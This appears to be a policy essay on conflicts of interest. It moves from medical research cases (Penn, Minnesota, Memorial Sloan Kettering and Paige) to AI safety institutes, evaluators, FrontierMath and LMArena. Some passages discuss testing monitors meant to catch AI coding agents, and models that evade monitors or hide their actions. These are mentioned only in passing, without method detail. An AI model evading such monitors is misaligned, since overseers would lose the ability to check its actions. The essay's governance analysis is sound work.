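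The University of Minnesota has several ways of finding these cases. Each year, its conflict staff review reports of royalties, gifts, purchases and company-sponsored research. The university's lawyers review any commercial deal that is worth more than $2 million or significantly affects the university's mission before serious talks begin. The licensing office must coordinate with the conflict staff when it drafts a licence that includes plans for clinical trials at the university.

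A small executive panel, made up of the review panel's chair and representatives of the compliance and legal offices, then decides whether a case needs the full panel. If it finds no conflict, it can close the case. This saves time, but it lets a few people end a review before any community member sees the case. A smaller organisation that copies the system should at least send its outside members a list of the cases it has closed.

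Minnesota's presumption is narrower than the AAMC's. It applies only when part of the university proposes to evaluate an invention that the university has licensed and still has a financial interest in, and the institutional review board finds that the study involves more than minimal risk to participants. It would cover a trial that implanted a licensed device, but probably not a questionnaire about one.

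The task force wants the committee making this decision to have members who are senior enough to challenge the institution's leaders and are outside the chain of command for research on people. They might include a trustee, a senior professor and someone with no professional, personal or financial ties to the institution. The task force strongly urges including at least one outside member, and recommends alternates to replace anyone who has a conflict in a particular case. It lets institutions use their existing committee on individual conflicts but notes the advantages of a separate one.

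**What counts as compelling.** The committee should consider the science, the size and type of the financial interest, how much the results could affect that interest, and the risk to participants. It should also ask whether the institution is uniquely qualified to do the work. A hospital that treats most of the country's patients with a rare disease has a strong argument, but a hospital that wants to run the trial because its staff invented the drug has a much weaker one, since other doctors could learn to give it. Even a uniquely qualified institution should avoid the conflict if it can when the research puts participants at serious risk.

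If the committee allows the study, it writes a management plan that sets conditions. The strongest condition short of selling the shares is to let another institution lead. The conflicted institution may then treat some of the patients in a multi-site trial, but it should not be the main site or coordinate the others. If it has to be the main site, a monitoring board with outside members can examine the results as they come in, a second review board from elsewhere can check the plans, and independent statisticians can analyse the data.

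Disclosure is the weakest condition because it leaves the conflict in place. The task force would have the institution disclose its interest to the review board, to participants and in every publication, but participants may not know how to use the information. *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* cites a survey of adults with diabetes or asthma in which disclosing financial interests made some trust the researchers less and others trust them more. Respondents were much more troubled by researchers holding equity than by researchers receiving a payment for each patient enrolled. A form that mentions only "a financial interest", as Penn's did, omits the kind of interest, which is what participants would care about most.

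The task force also warned about senior scientists who hand a study to a junior colleague in name only to escape review. A committee can guard against this by asking who designed the study, who can change it and who will decide when to publish. At Minnesota, anyone who violates a management plan can lose their job.

### The gap in federal law

Universities follow these procedures for institutional conflicts largely by choice. The Public Health Service rule on researchers' shareholdings, 42 CFR Part 50, Subpart F, covers only investigators. According to COGR, an investigator is anyone responsible for designing, conducting or reporting the research. Investigators must disclose any equity in a related private company, and an interest in a related public company if the shares and the past year's payments together exceed $5,000. They must also count the interests of their spouses and dependent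 children.

If the Penn trial began today, Wilson would have to disclose his Genovo shares, and Penn would have to decide whether those shares could significantly affect the research. The rule would not require Penn to disclose or review its own 3.2 percent stake in the company.

The government has known about this gap since at least 2001, when GAO's *Biomedical Research* called on the Department of Health and Human Services to issue regulations or guidance on institutional conflicts. In 2004, the department published guidance asking institutions to consider whether their financial relationships could harm research participants, but the guidance had no regulatory force.

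The department had another chance to regulate institutional conflicts when it revised the rule in 2011. It had asked the public in 2009 whether it should, but decided that the subject needed more study first. The revision instead halved the main threshold for investigators from $10,000 to $5,000 and removed the threshold for shares in private companies. A rule for institutions would be hard to write. A $5,000 threshold may suit a scientist's savings, but a university endowment could exceed it in hundreds of companies. Regulators would also have to decide who should review a university's own finances.

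Later changes have not filled the gap. The Department of Energy's interim policy closely follows the Public Health Service rule, including its focus on investigators. Minnesota's 2025 policy still uses the $5,000 thresholds for researchers with Public Health Service or Energy Department funding and relies on the university's own rules for institutional conflicts.

Even an AI safety nonprofit that takes federal money may not be covered by the rules on individuals' conflicts of interest. The National Science Foundation requires a conflict policy only from organisations with more than 50 employees, so an institute with 30 staff could receive one of its grants without any policy on its researchers' shares.

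### Testing an affiliate's AI monitor

Suppose an institute owns 10 percent of a $50 million monitoring company, and a developer asks the institute to test the company's software. If the results are good, the developer will let its coding agents work without a person checking each change.

The AAMC's presumption was meant partly to protect the integrity of research, and that reason applies fully to AI testing. The institute could argue that the medical rules do not apply, because Penn's outside panel distinguished new therapies from investments in computer technology, which it said "involve no responsibilities for patient care". But the developer will remove its human checks because of the report, so a lenient test could still harm its customers later.

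The institute therefore needs a different trigger from Minnesota's, since a test without human participants would never count as "more than minimal risk". The presumption should instead apply if outsiders, such as customers, developers or regulators, will use the report to decide whether to buy, deploy or approve the product. The institute could still help its affiliate find bugs, provided that neither of them presents the work as an independent evaluation.

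The committee could consist of one director with no ties to the affiliate and two outsiders, perhaps a statistician and a computer security researcher. Outsiders should be the majority because even an independent director of a small nonprofit may worry about next year's budget. The committee must be able to refuse the test as well as attach conditions to it.

The institute may say that it is uniquely qualified because it has the only large collection of recordings of unreleased AI models misbehaving. That is a good reason to use the recordings, but another evaluator could run the test with them if the developer agreed to share them. The institute may also say that its staff understand the monitor better than anyone. If that is because they helped to build it, it is a reason to keep them away from the test. A launch in three weeks is not a compelling reason for the institute to run the test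 either, since the developer chose the date. The committee should take the institute's argument more seriously if no other evaluator can get access and the developer would otherwise deploy the monitor untested, because a conflicted test with strong conditions could then be better than none.

Most of the medical conditions have an equivalent:

| Condition in a clinical trial | Equivalent for an AI monitor | How well it transfers |
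|---|---|---|
| Another hospital leads | Another evaluator picks the tasks and runs the test, while the institute supplies recordings | Well, if the developer grants access |
| Outside monitors follow the results | An outsider sees a log of every run, including abandoned ones | Well, because software can record runs automatically |
| Independent statisticians analyse the data | An outside analyst scores the outputs without knowing which product produced them | Very well, because relabelling files is easy |
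| A second review board approves the plans | An outside panel approves the tasks and pass mark before testing | Poorly, unless a contract gives the panel power |
| Participants learn of the financial interest | The developer and readers learn the size and value of the stake | Partly, because the people at risk may never see the report |
| The institution sells its shares | The institute sells or gives away its shares before testing | Poorly, because private shares are hard to sell |

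AI tests are easier to repeat than medical ones. A hospital can't give the same patient the same first dose twice, but a second evaluator can rerun the monitor on the same 100 recordings in an afternoon. If the institute reports that the monitor caught 85 attacks and the second evaluator finds 84, readers have much less reason to worry that the institute's shares influenced the result. Rerunning the test would not detect a biased choice of recordings, so somebody independent must also approve those in advance.

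### Replacing the outside review board

No law gives outsiders the power to stop an AI institute's test the way a review board can stop a hospital's trial. The institute would have to create that power by contract, for example by promising its donors not to publish an evaluation of an affiliate's product unless an outside panel has approved the plan.

Another AI evaluator would understand the technical questions best, but it may compete for the same clients or expect a lenient review of its own affiliate in return. A government testing institute has no equity at stake, but it may be too busy to review small studies and may want the results for its own purposes. A university's conflict-of-interest committee has experience with financial conflicts but may know little about AI.

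A panel shared by several safety nonprofits looks like the best option for small organisations. If five institutes split an annual cost of $150,000, each would pay $30,000, and no single institute could dismiss a reviewer who gave an unwelcome answer. The fee should not depend on how many studies the panel approves, and no affiliate should pay it.

The panel should also see the final report. In the Penn case, the review board approved a consent form that mentioned the monkey deaths and told the researchers not to change it without permission. *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* argues that the board then trusted them to comply, and that mandatory checks after approval would presumably have caught the change. An AI panel could compare the published tasks and pass mark with the ones it approved in a few hours.

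### Testing a rival's product

The institute has the same conflict when it tests a rival's monitor. Suppose a harsh report on the rival sends customers to the affiliate and raises the affiliate's value by 10 percent. The institute's stake gains $500,000, just as it would if a favourable report on the affiliate had raised its value by that much. The conflict is easier to miss because the report may never mention the affiliate.

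A policy copied from medicine could also fail to cover research on a rival's product. The AAMC task force's list of triggers covers royalties from the product under study and shares in the company sponsoring the study, and research on a rival's product involves neither. The task force's general definition does cover such research, because the institute's shares could reasonably appear to affect it. Minnesota's definition extends to companies whose commercial interests may be affected by the university's research on human participants, which could include a competitor of the company whose product is being tested. But its presumption covers only inventions the university has licensed.

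An AI institute should therefore apply the presumption to any product that competes with its affiliate's, and to studies of the whole market, such as a test of whether any monitor can catch a capable model that is trying to hide its actions. A bad result in a market-wide study could hurt the affiliate more than losing a comparison with one rival.

A rival also has good reason to refuse a test, since a thorough one may require it to show how its software works to an institute that partly owns a competitor. If rivals refuse and the affiliate agrees, the institute will publish mostly about its own affiliate. Comparing the affiliate's product with a rival's would be worse still, because every choice of task could favor one over the other.

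Readers might sensibly trust the institute more when it reports a finding that costs it money, such as that the rival's monitor is better. But it can't solve the problem by publishing only those findings. Once readers noticed the pattern, they would take its silence about a rival to mean that the rival had done badly.

The institute should usually send the work to an evaluator with no shares in either company. If it discovers a dangerous flaw in a rival's monitor by accident, it should not stay quiet. It can report the flaw to the rival and the outside panel on the same day, then let another evaluator confirm it and publish.

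## Rules for people who serve both the institution and the company

Even if an institute sends every test of its affiliate's product to another evaluator, some of its employees may also work for the affiliate. Those people influence decisions that study reviews don't cover, such as whom to hire, which data to share and what to publish first.

The institution can ask someone who also serves the company to disclose the conflict, recuse themselves, take leave, divest or resign. Taking leave means the person does only one of the jobs at a time. Divesting removes the financial interest but not any loyalty to the company. Resigning from one post ends the dual role, though the person may keep shares. The right choice depends mostly on how often the conflict will come up and whether anyone at the institution can overrule the person.

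### Five common dual roles

A scientist who founds a company and keeps her research post can favour the company without altering any data, by choosing questions it wants answered or showing it results months before its competitors see them. The University of Minnesota's *Individual Conflicts of Interest and Standards Governing Relationships with Business Entities* generally bars researchers from taking personal pay or equity from a company during a study of human participants that the company sponsors or that evaluates its product. The ban lasts until enrolment has closed and the main result has been published. A review panel can make an exception only in compelling circumstances. Researchers may still consult for the company if the panel agrees in advance, the university receives the fee, and none of it goes toward their salaries.

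An AI institute could apply the same rule to any evaluation that outsiders will rely on. The founder would then have to choose between keeping her shares and working on evaluations in her company's market, but she could continue unrelated research. If the company needs most of her week, a year's unpaid leave separates the two roles better than splitting her time. The institute should decide before the leave starts what she must give up to return.

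A director who sits on both boards owes loyalty to both organizations. Suppose the institute finds a flaw in the company's monitor a week before the company signs a large customer. She has a duty to warn the company, but also a duty to keep the institute's unpublished finding confidential. Recusing herself from the vote doesn't help, because she already knows about the flaw. Recusal is adequate for rare and predictable decisions, such as renewing a licence. If the institute regularly studies the company's market, she should resign from one board. The institute can fill its seat on the company's board with an outsider who owns no shares and doesn't see research before publication.

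A conflict of interest is harder to manage when the shareholder is an executive. A research director who owns 2 percent of a $50 million company has $1 million at stake, and she also sets budgets and decides promotions. Even if she steps out of every discussion of the company, the researchers who remain still depend on her for raises. She should give up either the shares or the executive post.

An engineer who spends three days a week at the institute and two at the company may have little power and few shares, but she carries information between them. If a developer lets the institute examine an unreleased model, she may learn how it evades monitors and unintentionally use that knowledge to improve the company's product. It would be safer for her to work at the company for six months at a time, on leave from the institute and without access to its systems. The company should pay the full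 cost of those months. Anyone who has seen a developer's secrets should not move to the company until those secrets are public or out of date.

Students and junior researchers usually have no financial interest in the company, so their disclosure or recusal would achieve nothing. The risk to them comes from a supervisor who steers a thesis towards the company's needs, delays a paper while the company files a patent, or hints that a good reference depends on unpaid help. Someone without shares in the company should approve any work a student does for it and be able to appoint a different supervisor. The student also needs a fixed date after which she may publish. At the University of Minnesota, staff who break the conflict rules can lose the right to supervise graduate students. A small nonprofit has no dean to handle complaints, so it should give junior staff the name of an outside director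 they can contact.

Minnesota's staff must report a new financial interest within 30 days, and its conflict office checks each management plan after 90 days and then every year. An institute could also check its plans after each funding round, when it revalues its own stake.

### Memorial Sloan Kettering and Paige

Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a nonprofit hospital in New York, had people in several of these roles at Paige.AI, which develops software that looks for cancer in images of tissue. In February 2018 the company announced $25 million in venture capital and exclusive access to the hospital's archive of 25 million tissue slides. The NYS Science & Technology Law Center reports that the licence ran for eight years. That September, ProPublica and The New York Times reported that the hospital had received about 9 percent of the company in return for the licence.

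Paige had three founders from inside the hospital, all with shares. David Klimstra chaired the pathology department, and Thomas Fuchs ran its computational pathology laboratory. Norman Selby sat on the executive committee of the hospital's board and was also Paige's executive chairman. Three other members of the hospital's board invested in the company.

The hospital did not get an independent valuation of the archive or invite competing bids, either of which would have helped it claim the legal presumption that the price was fair. Richard Beattie, the board's honorary chairman, said it had relied on some of the investors to set a value, with guidance from hedge fund leaders on the board. He said a law firm, which he did not name, had called it a good deal. Beattie also said the hospital had been "desperate" and could not find investors. That is hard to reconcile with Klimstra's statement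 to colleagues that Google had twice asked for access to the slides and been refused. Beattie said there had never been serious talks with Google.

The hospital's pathologists objected strongly, and some said they had learned of the deal online. They and their predecessors had spent 60 years building the archive that made the company valuable, yet only the founders received shares. They also worried about patients, 30 to 40 percent of whom typically do not consent to sharing their data. Klimstra replied that an ethics board had approved the project and that the hospital would remove personal information from those patients' images and notes. The hospital's chief operating officer admitted that it had not expected the objections.

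Memorial Sloan Kettering said that everyone with an interest in Paige's formation had a management plan that kept them out of the hospital's decisions about the company. Such plans can protect later decisions, but they couldn't correct a price that investors had helped to set. The plans also left Klimstra in charge of the department whose work the company used. The hospital promised the department research funding under the licence and special consideration if the hospital's shares made money. This partly answered the complaint about fairness, but it also gave every pathologist a reason to want Paige to succeed.

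After reporters began asking questions, Klimstra said he would divest. He regretted that his shares had become a distraction from running the department. If he had sold them before the deal, he could have advised the hospital on the archive's value without a personal stake in the answer.

The chief medical officer, José Baselga, was in trouble at the same time because ProPublica and The New York Times had found that he left millions of dollars in industry payments out of his journal disclosures. About $3 million came from the drug company Genentech for his share of Seragon Pharmaceuticals, a different company from Boston University's Seragen. Becker's Hospital Review's *Memorial Sloan Kettering CMO failed to disclose conflicts of interest* reports that the omissions affected more than 100 papers, or about 60 percent of what he had published since 2013. He also chaired Paige's scientific advisory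 board.

Disclosure rules are especially weak for start-ups. The US government publishes a database of companies' payments to doctors, but start-ups with no approved products don't report to it, as ProPublica pointed out. An institution that checked its staff's disclosures against the database would miss most payments from a young spinout. There is no similar database of payments to AI researchers.

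Baselga resigned within days. Tax filings later showed that the hospital had paid him more than $1.5 million in severance (Thomas and Ornstein, 2020). The hospital also dropped its plan to make its research on AI in cancer treatment the theme of its annual fund-raising campaign, according to KFF Health News' *Sloan Kettering Pivots Away From Highlighting Artificial Intelligence In Fundraising Campaign*.

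### When the conflicted person is in charge

Recusal works only if someone else notices the conflict, enforces the rule and makes the decision. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, all three steps failed when senior executives had conflicts. The hospital hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton to find out why, and ProPublica reported the firm's findings in April 2019.

Until 2014, the hospital's executives had to clear their company ties with a conflict-of-interest committee. The hospital then exempted them because the committee reported to them. Mark Goodman, the lawyer who presented the findings, thought this reasoning made sense. But the general counsel's office, which took over reviewing these ties, never set up a formal procedure. The hospital did not put into effect plans for managing some executives' conflicts, either because someone thought the plans unnecessary or because nobody realised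 they were needed. Hospital policy already called for a board committee on conflicts, but the hospital had never formed one. Researchers often did not know that executives had a financial stake in their studies.

The firm interviewed 36 people and examined 25,000 documents. It found no intentional misconduct and no sign that the conflicts had harmed patients or compromised research. The hospital paid for the review and declined to release the findings, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was. The account of the broken procedures is more persuasive, since the hospital had no reason to exaggerate them.

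A small institute would run into the same problem sooner. If its chief executive owns shares in an affiliate and withdraws from a licence negotiation, the decision passes to a deputy whose salary she sets. Sending the decision to the board works only if the board is independent. Suppose three of five directors own shares and the rules require three directors for a valid vote. The board then can't act unless a conflicted director takes part. Overlapping boards, as at OpenAI, create the same problem even if nobody owns shares.

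Independent directors can take over the decision on a single sale or licence, but a chief executive's conflict seldom ends with one deal. If she would have to recuse herself from a quarter of the board's business, she should divest or resign, because someone else would be doing that part of her job.

Memorial Sloan Kettering's new rules rely much less on recusal by its leaders. ProPublica reported that in January 2019 the hospital barred its top executives from serving on the boards of drug and health care companies. The chief executive, Craig Thompson, had already left the board of the drug company Merck, which paid him about $300,000 in 2017. The hospital also barred members of its own board from investing in start-ups it had helped found, and barred employees who represented it on company boards from accepting shares or other personal pay for doing so. One vice president had received a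 stake worth nearly $1.4 million for such work.

In April the hospital added the missing board committee, public disclosure of researchers' financial interests, a more centralized review of outside work, and regular audits. It also limited how much individuals could earn from discoveries made there. The ban on investing would have prevented four board members from investing in Paige. That might have made the company harder to fund, which is a real drawback, but the hospital would have had to persuade outsiders that the price was right.

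In August 2025 the health technology company Tempus AI bought Paige for $81.25 million, mostly in stock (Tempus, 2025). According to MedTech Dive, this was less than 40 percent of the money Paige was publicly known to have raised from its backers.

It is unclear how much the hospital earned from its shares. Tempus' *Prospectus Supplement*, a filing with the US securities regulator, lists 17,915 Tempus shares issued under a new licence from the hospital and 125,404 issued under a settlement of claims among the hospital, Paige and Tempus. Together, these were worth about $11 million at the closing price of $76.30 on 26 August. The filing does not describe the claims or show what the hospital received for its original 9 percent. If Paige's investors had the right to be repaid first, ordinary shares may have earned nothing. Control of the slides may have been worth more to the hospital than its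 stake in the company.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

An institution that tries to influence the law can face a conflict even if it never tests its affiliate's product. In 2024, Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company. *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024) argued that Gray Swan's tools seemed well placed to supply the audit data the bill would require. If so, Hendrycks's nonprofit was lobbying for a law that would create customers for his company.

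Gray Swan (2024) denied this. It said it took no position on the bill and would not design its products to meet the audit requirements or become a compliance auditor. It also announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. California's legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it that September, according to Fortune (2024).

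Divestment was the right choice, even if Gray Swan's denial was sincere. A start-up can change its products within months, and a new law would have given it a good reason to, so outsiders would have had to keep checking what it sold. Recusal would have been unconvincing because Hendrycks ran the nonprofit and was publicly associated with the bill. Once he had no shares, it mattered much less whether the bill would help the company.

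The statement did not specify whether Hendrycks would sell the shares, give them away or return them to the company. A sale to a friend with an option to buy the shares back would leave the conflict in place, so an institution that requires divestment should ask for the date, the type of recipient and written assurance that no such option exists. Hendrycks also kept a working relationship with Gray Swan, so someone else at the nonprofit should decide whether to recommend or test the company's products.

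He could have avoided the dispute by not taking the equity. He told TIME that as a safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, he held no shares and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts. Few people can afford to work on those terms, so an institute that wants its staff to advise companies without pay should count the time as part of their jobs.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder and associate director of the research institute Epoch AI, left with three other employees to start Mechanize, whose stated aim was to "enable the full automation of the economy". Fortune reported that social media users were mocking Mechanize and questioning Epoch's integrity. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025) described concern that the venture would damage Epoch's reputation. Epoch had already lost some trust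 over how it disclosed OpenAI's funding of a mathematics benchmark.

The critics' main complaints were that donors worried about AI risk had paid for research and training that the founders would now use to speed up AI, and that Mechanize might be using Epoch's benchmarks without paying for them. One of the founders denied misusing any grant and said the company did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. Some critics thought the word "meaningful" would still allow too much, but no evidence emerged in the exchange that Mechanize had taken anything.

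The first complaint is harder to settle. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that one donor, Coefficient Giving, gave the institute about $13.2 million from June 2022 to April 2024, mostly as general support. That money helped pay for the founders to learn about AI trends over several years. But a general support grant funds research and does not normally restrict what the researchers do afterwards. Coefficient Giving also gave Epoch $8.5 million in the month Mechanize launched and $22.7 million in October 2026, so Epoch does not seem to have lost its largest supporter over the episode.

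Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, responded in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch was "not a company incubator" but that it was natural for staff to move on, including to projects based on very different beliefs about AI. If staff wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch, Epoch "might negotiate deals with them at a fair price". This principle is reasonable, but it is a weak rule because it doesn't commit Epoch to charging anything, define which work counts, or set a waiting period.

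Sevilla also mentioned that Marius Hobbhahn, another Epoch co-founder, had left to create Apollo Research. Hobbhahn took knowledge and contacts with him too, but donors worried about AI risk were more likely to welcome Apollo than Mechanize. Some of the anger at Mechanize was therefore about its purpose. A fair departure rule can't apply only to companies the institute dislikes, and a rule that would have stopped Mechanize might also have stopped Apollo.

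### Rules for people who leave

Conflicts are hardest to manage when people leave the institute to start a company. There may be no shares to sell and no vote to withdraw from, but the founders still take donor-funded know-how and some of the institute's reputation with them. The harm may also start before they leave, because a researcher who plans to start a company may choose projects that will help it.

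A cooling-off period bars former staff from certain work for a fixed time. If the institute pays them to wait, four people on $200,000 a year would cost it $400,000 over six months, or 4 percent of a $10 million budget. If it doesn't pay them, only people with savings could afford to leave and start a company. California, where many AI companies are based, voids most contracts that stop former employees from competing. A cooling-off period would also deter applicants with the best alternatives, who are often the ones an institute most wants to hire.

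The institute can apply the cooling-off period to itself instead. For a year after the founders leave, it would not test, endorse or buy from the new company, and their closest colleagues would take no part in any later evaluation of it. This prevents favours to friends without restricting anyone's career. Like any conflict-of-interest rule, it wouldn't satisfy people who object to the company's existence.

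An invention assignment agreement, the kind of contract at issue between Stanford and Roche, can protect unpublished code, private test tasks and data, but not know-how. An institute could then sell what the agreement covers to a departing founder at a fair price. Narrow agreements are common and should put off few staff. An agreement that also claims weekend projects would drive away people who like to build things in their spare time, and California law restricts such claims.

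Limits on the use of the institute's name are the easiest rule to adopt and probably the weakest, because investors will still see the connection in the founders' biographies. Former staff should be free to list their old jobs, but their company shouldn't use the institute's logo or suggest that the institute supports it. The institute can at least disclose in a short public statement on launch day whether it owns shares in the company, has sold or licensed anything to it, or plans to work with it.

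Institutes should also require staff to report a planned company when they first seek investors or recruit a colleague, and should then move them off work that would help it. People will hide their plans if they expect to lose their jobs for reporting them, so the institute could promise to keep them on for three months after they report, on projects unrelated to the company. For a researcher earning $200,000 a year, that would cost $50,000 at most, and the institute would still get three months of useful work.

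## Keeping AI evaluations independent of clients and donors

An evaluator can have reasons to go easy on the company it is testing even if it owns no shares and none of its employees has a second job. Suppose a nonprofit with a $10 million budget tests AI models before their release. One developer pays it $2 million a year, and its largest donor made his fortune by investing early in the same developer. After a harsh report, the developer could cancel the contract and stop sharing its unreleased models, and the donor could lose money. Losing access might do the most damage, because other clients and donors can replace the money, but only the developer can show the nonprofit its unreleased models, training records and logs of what its models did inside the company.

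### What four evaluators promise

METR, a nonprofit funded mainly by donations, studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. FAR.AI, a nonprofit safety research group, publishes its consulting rules under the title *We are committed to transparency*. Apollo set out its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), two months before it announced its conversion into a company. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, has an independence policy and described its terms for one job in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

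| | METR | FAR.AI | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from AI developers | None | Market rates where practical, up to 10% of revenue | Market rates, never dependent on the result | None for the OpenAI pilot |
| Other support from developers | Free use of their models | Gifts from charities acting for developers count towards the 10% | No grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Computing, devices and desks for the pilot |
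| Publication | Discloses when a developer has redacted a report | Keeps the right to publish what is not confidential | Refuses work that would misrepresent its research | Controls its report, subject to redactions |
| Own product | None | None | Watcher, a monitor for coding agents | Docent, a tool for analysing agents' behaviour |

METR takes no fees from developers, so they can't punish it by cancelling a contract. It also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". This rule keeps those employees, many of whom own shares in their companies, from funding the people who judge their employer. It also covers donations that an employee asks a charitable fund to make.

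METR does accept free tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models. When a developer supplies the tokens for a test of its own model, it only saves the evaluator's donors an expense. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. If an evaluator spent $20 million in cash and used free tokens worth $4 million, developers would be supplying a sixth of its resources. METR calls its free tokens "significant", but readers could better judge its dependence on developers if it published the tokens' value at ordinary prices.

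FAR.AI charges developers so that it doesn't subsidise them, but it limits those fees to 10 percent of its total income. If it received $9 million from other sources, it could earn up to $1 million from developers. If the other income fell to $4.5 million, the limit would fall to $500,000. FAR.AI therefore can't replace lost donations with developers' fees, which it would be most tempted to do when donations fall. A single developer could still supply the whole 10 percent.

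FAR.AI has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It may withhold a finding to prevent harm, for example until a developer has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from competitors. It also makes a large exception for confidential information, which often prevents it from commenting on its tests of unreleased models. FAR.AI promises never to give up its right to comment on publicly available models, so it could repeat a test that had worrying results after the model's release, though by then people would already be using the model.

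Apollo Research argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as in other established industries. Its ban on fees that depend on the result prevents the crudest pressure, but a satisfied client is still more likely to come back. If a developer pays $1 million a year and would normally renew for four more years, a harsh first report puts $4 million at risk even though no payment depended on the finding. Apollo also recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. This works for an engineer who owns shares in OpenAI, but not for Apollo's own interest in keeping OpenAI as a client, which everyone on its staff shares. The rules don't mention product sales, so they would allow Apollo to sell Watcher to a developer it was evaluating.

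Transluce and its staff are accepting no payment for the OpenAI pilot. But the two organisations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access. They have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while negotiating for the second. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which would at least let readers see if it backed down.

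### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

None of these rules helps if a contract keeps the funder's name secret. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original and very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. At about the same time, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark had not known who was paying.

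Tamay Besiroglu, who later left Epoch to start Mechanize, admitted the mistake in January 2025. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on them.

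Epoch later clarified that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back as a check. A model that had memorised the other solutions would do much worse on those 50. But 50 problems are too few to catch subtle cheating. If a model's true success rate is 25 percent, chance alone will often move its score by 6 percentage points in either direction.

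In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it solved only about 10 percent of the problems. By publishing the result, Epoch showed that it was willing to release a disappointing score for its funder. The score does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the two tests used different versions of the model, amounts of computing and sets of problems. Epoch seems to have handled the testing better than the contract. It could have avoided most of the damage by refusing to keep the funding secret, telling the mathematicians before they started and getting the promise about training in writing.

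### LMArena's move from Berkeley to business

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started LMArena in 2023 as a free website called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into a ranking, much as chess federations rate players from the results of their games. Developers soon began to advertise their models' places in the ranking.

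The team formed a company, LMArena, in April 2025. A month later it raised $100 million at a reported valuation of $600 million. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round with UC Investments, which manages the University of California's endowment and pension money, so the university owns part of a company that grew out of its own research. That September LMArena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. By January 2026 it had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and reported sales of about $30 million a year. If one developer supplied $6 million of that, LMArena would depend on a company it ranks for a fifth of its sales.

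The best-known criticism of the ranking appeared just before LMArena started selling evaluations. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 versions before Llama 4, enough for luck alone to raise the best score. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 percent. Developers can use such data to tune their models to the kinds of questions visitors ask.

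LMArena disputed several of the paper's figures. It replied that any developer could submit models for private testing, that it had announced this policy in 2024, and that testing helps developers find the version people like most. It also argued that any lucky advantage soon disappears as new votes arrive after a model's release. New votes should correct for luck if the site keeps collecting enough of them, but they wouldn't remove an advantage gained from data, because a model tuned to the site's visitors would keep winning their votes. Several of the critics had an interest of their own because they worked for Cohere, a developer that LMArena ranks.

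The paper covers a period before LMArena sold evaluations, so it can't show that payments affected the ranking. It suggests that large developers had advantages even then, since the site needed their models to attract visitors. LMArena could reduce both problems by listing its paying customers beside the ranking and publishing how many private versions each developer had tested.

### AEF-1 and the open letter

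Evaluators have since tried to agree on common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in about themselves. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio were early adopters.

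Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of undisclosed industry ties in social media research, quotes AEF-1's main rules on independence in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The company under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts, including any shares that the company's competitors hold in the evaluator and any staff who work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation. AEF-1 bans control but mostly relies on disclosure for weaker ties. Under these rules, Epoch would have had to disclose OpenAI's funding if it had presented its FrontierMath scores as an independent evaluation.

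In the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 18 September 2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked for stricter terms for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. They want each company to host several evaluating organisations, give them the same access as its own senior risk assessors, and let them speak directly to its board. The company could redact a report only for a limited time, and only to protect things such as security, privacy and intellectual property. It could not retaliate against evaluators for an unflattering conclusion, and their funding should be secure enough that such a conclusion would not end it.

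Under the letter's rule on money, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, pay it according to what it finds, or have "other significant commercial business" with it. The word "other" leaves room for a fee for the evaluation itself, so both Apollo's market rates and FAR.AI's capped consulting could comply. The signatories did not define "significant". Staff of METR, Transluce and FAR.AI signed in a personal capacity, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, who holds the first mission seat on Apollo's board.

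### Whether an evaluator can also sell monitoring

Suppose a company charges a developer $1 million to evaluate a model and also sells the developer $3 million of monitoring software a year. The company clearly fails the letter's test, because a harsh report would endanger software revenue worth three times the evaluation fee. A $20,000 subscription would probably pass. To avoid arguing over each case, an evaluator could limit such sales to, for example, 1 percent of its revenue for any developer it has evaluated in the past year or expects to evaluate in the next. Similarly, US law has barred accounting firms since 2002 from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

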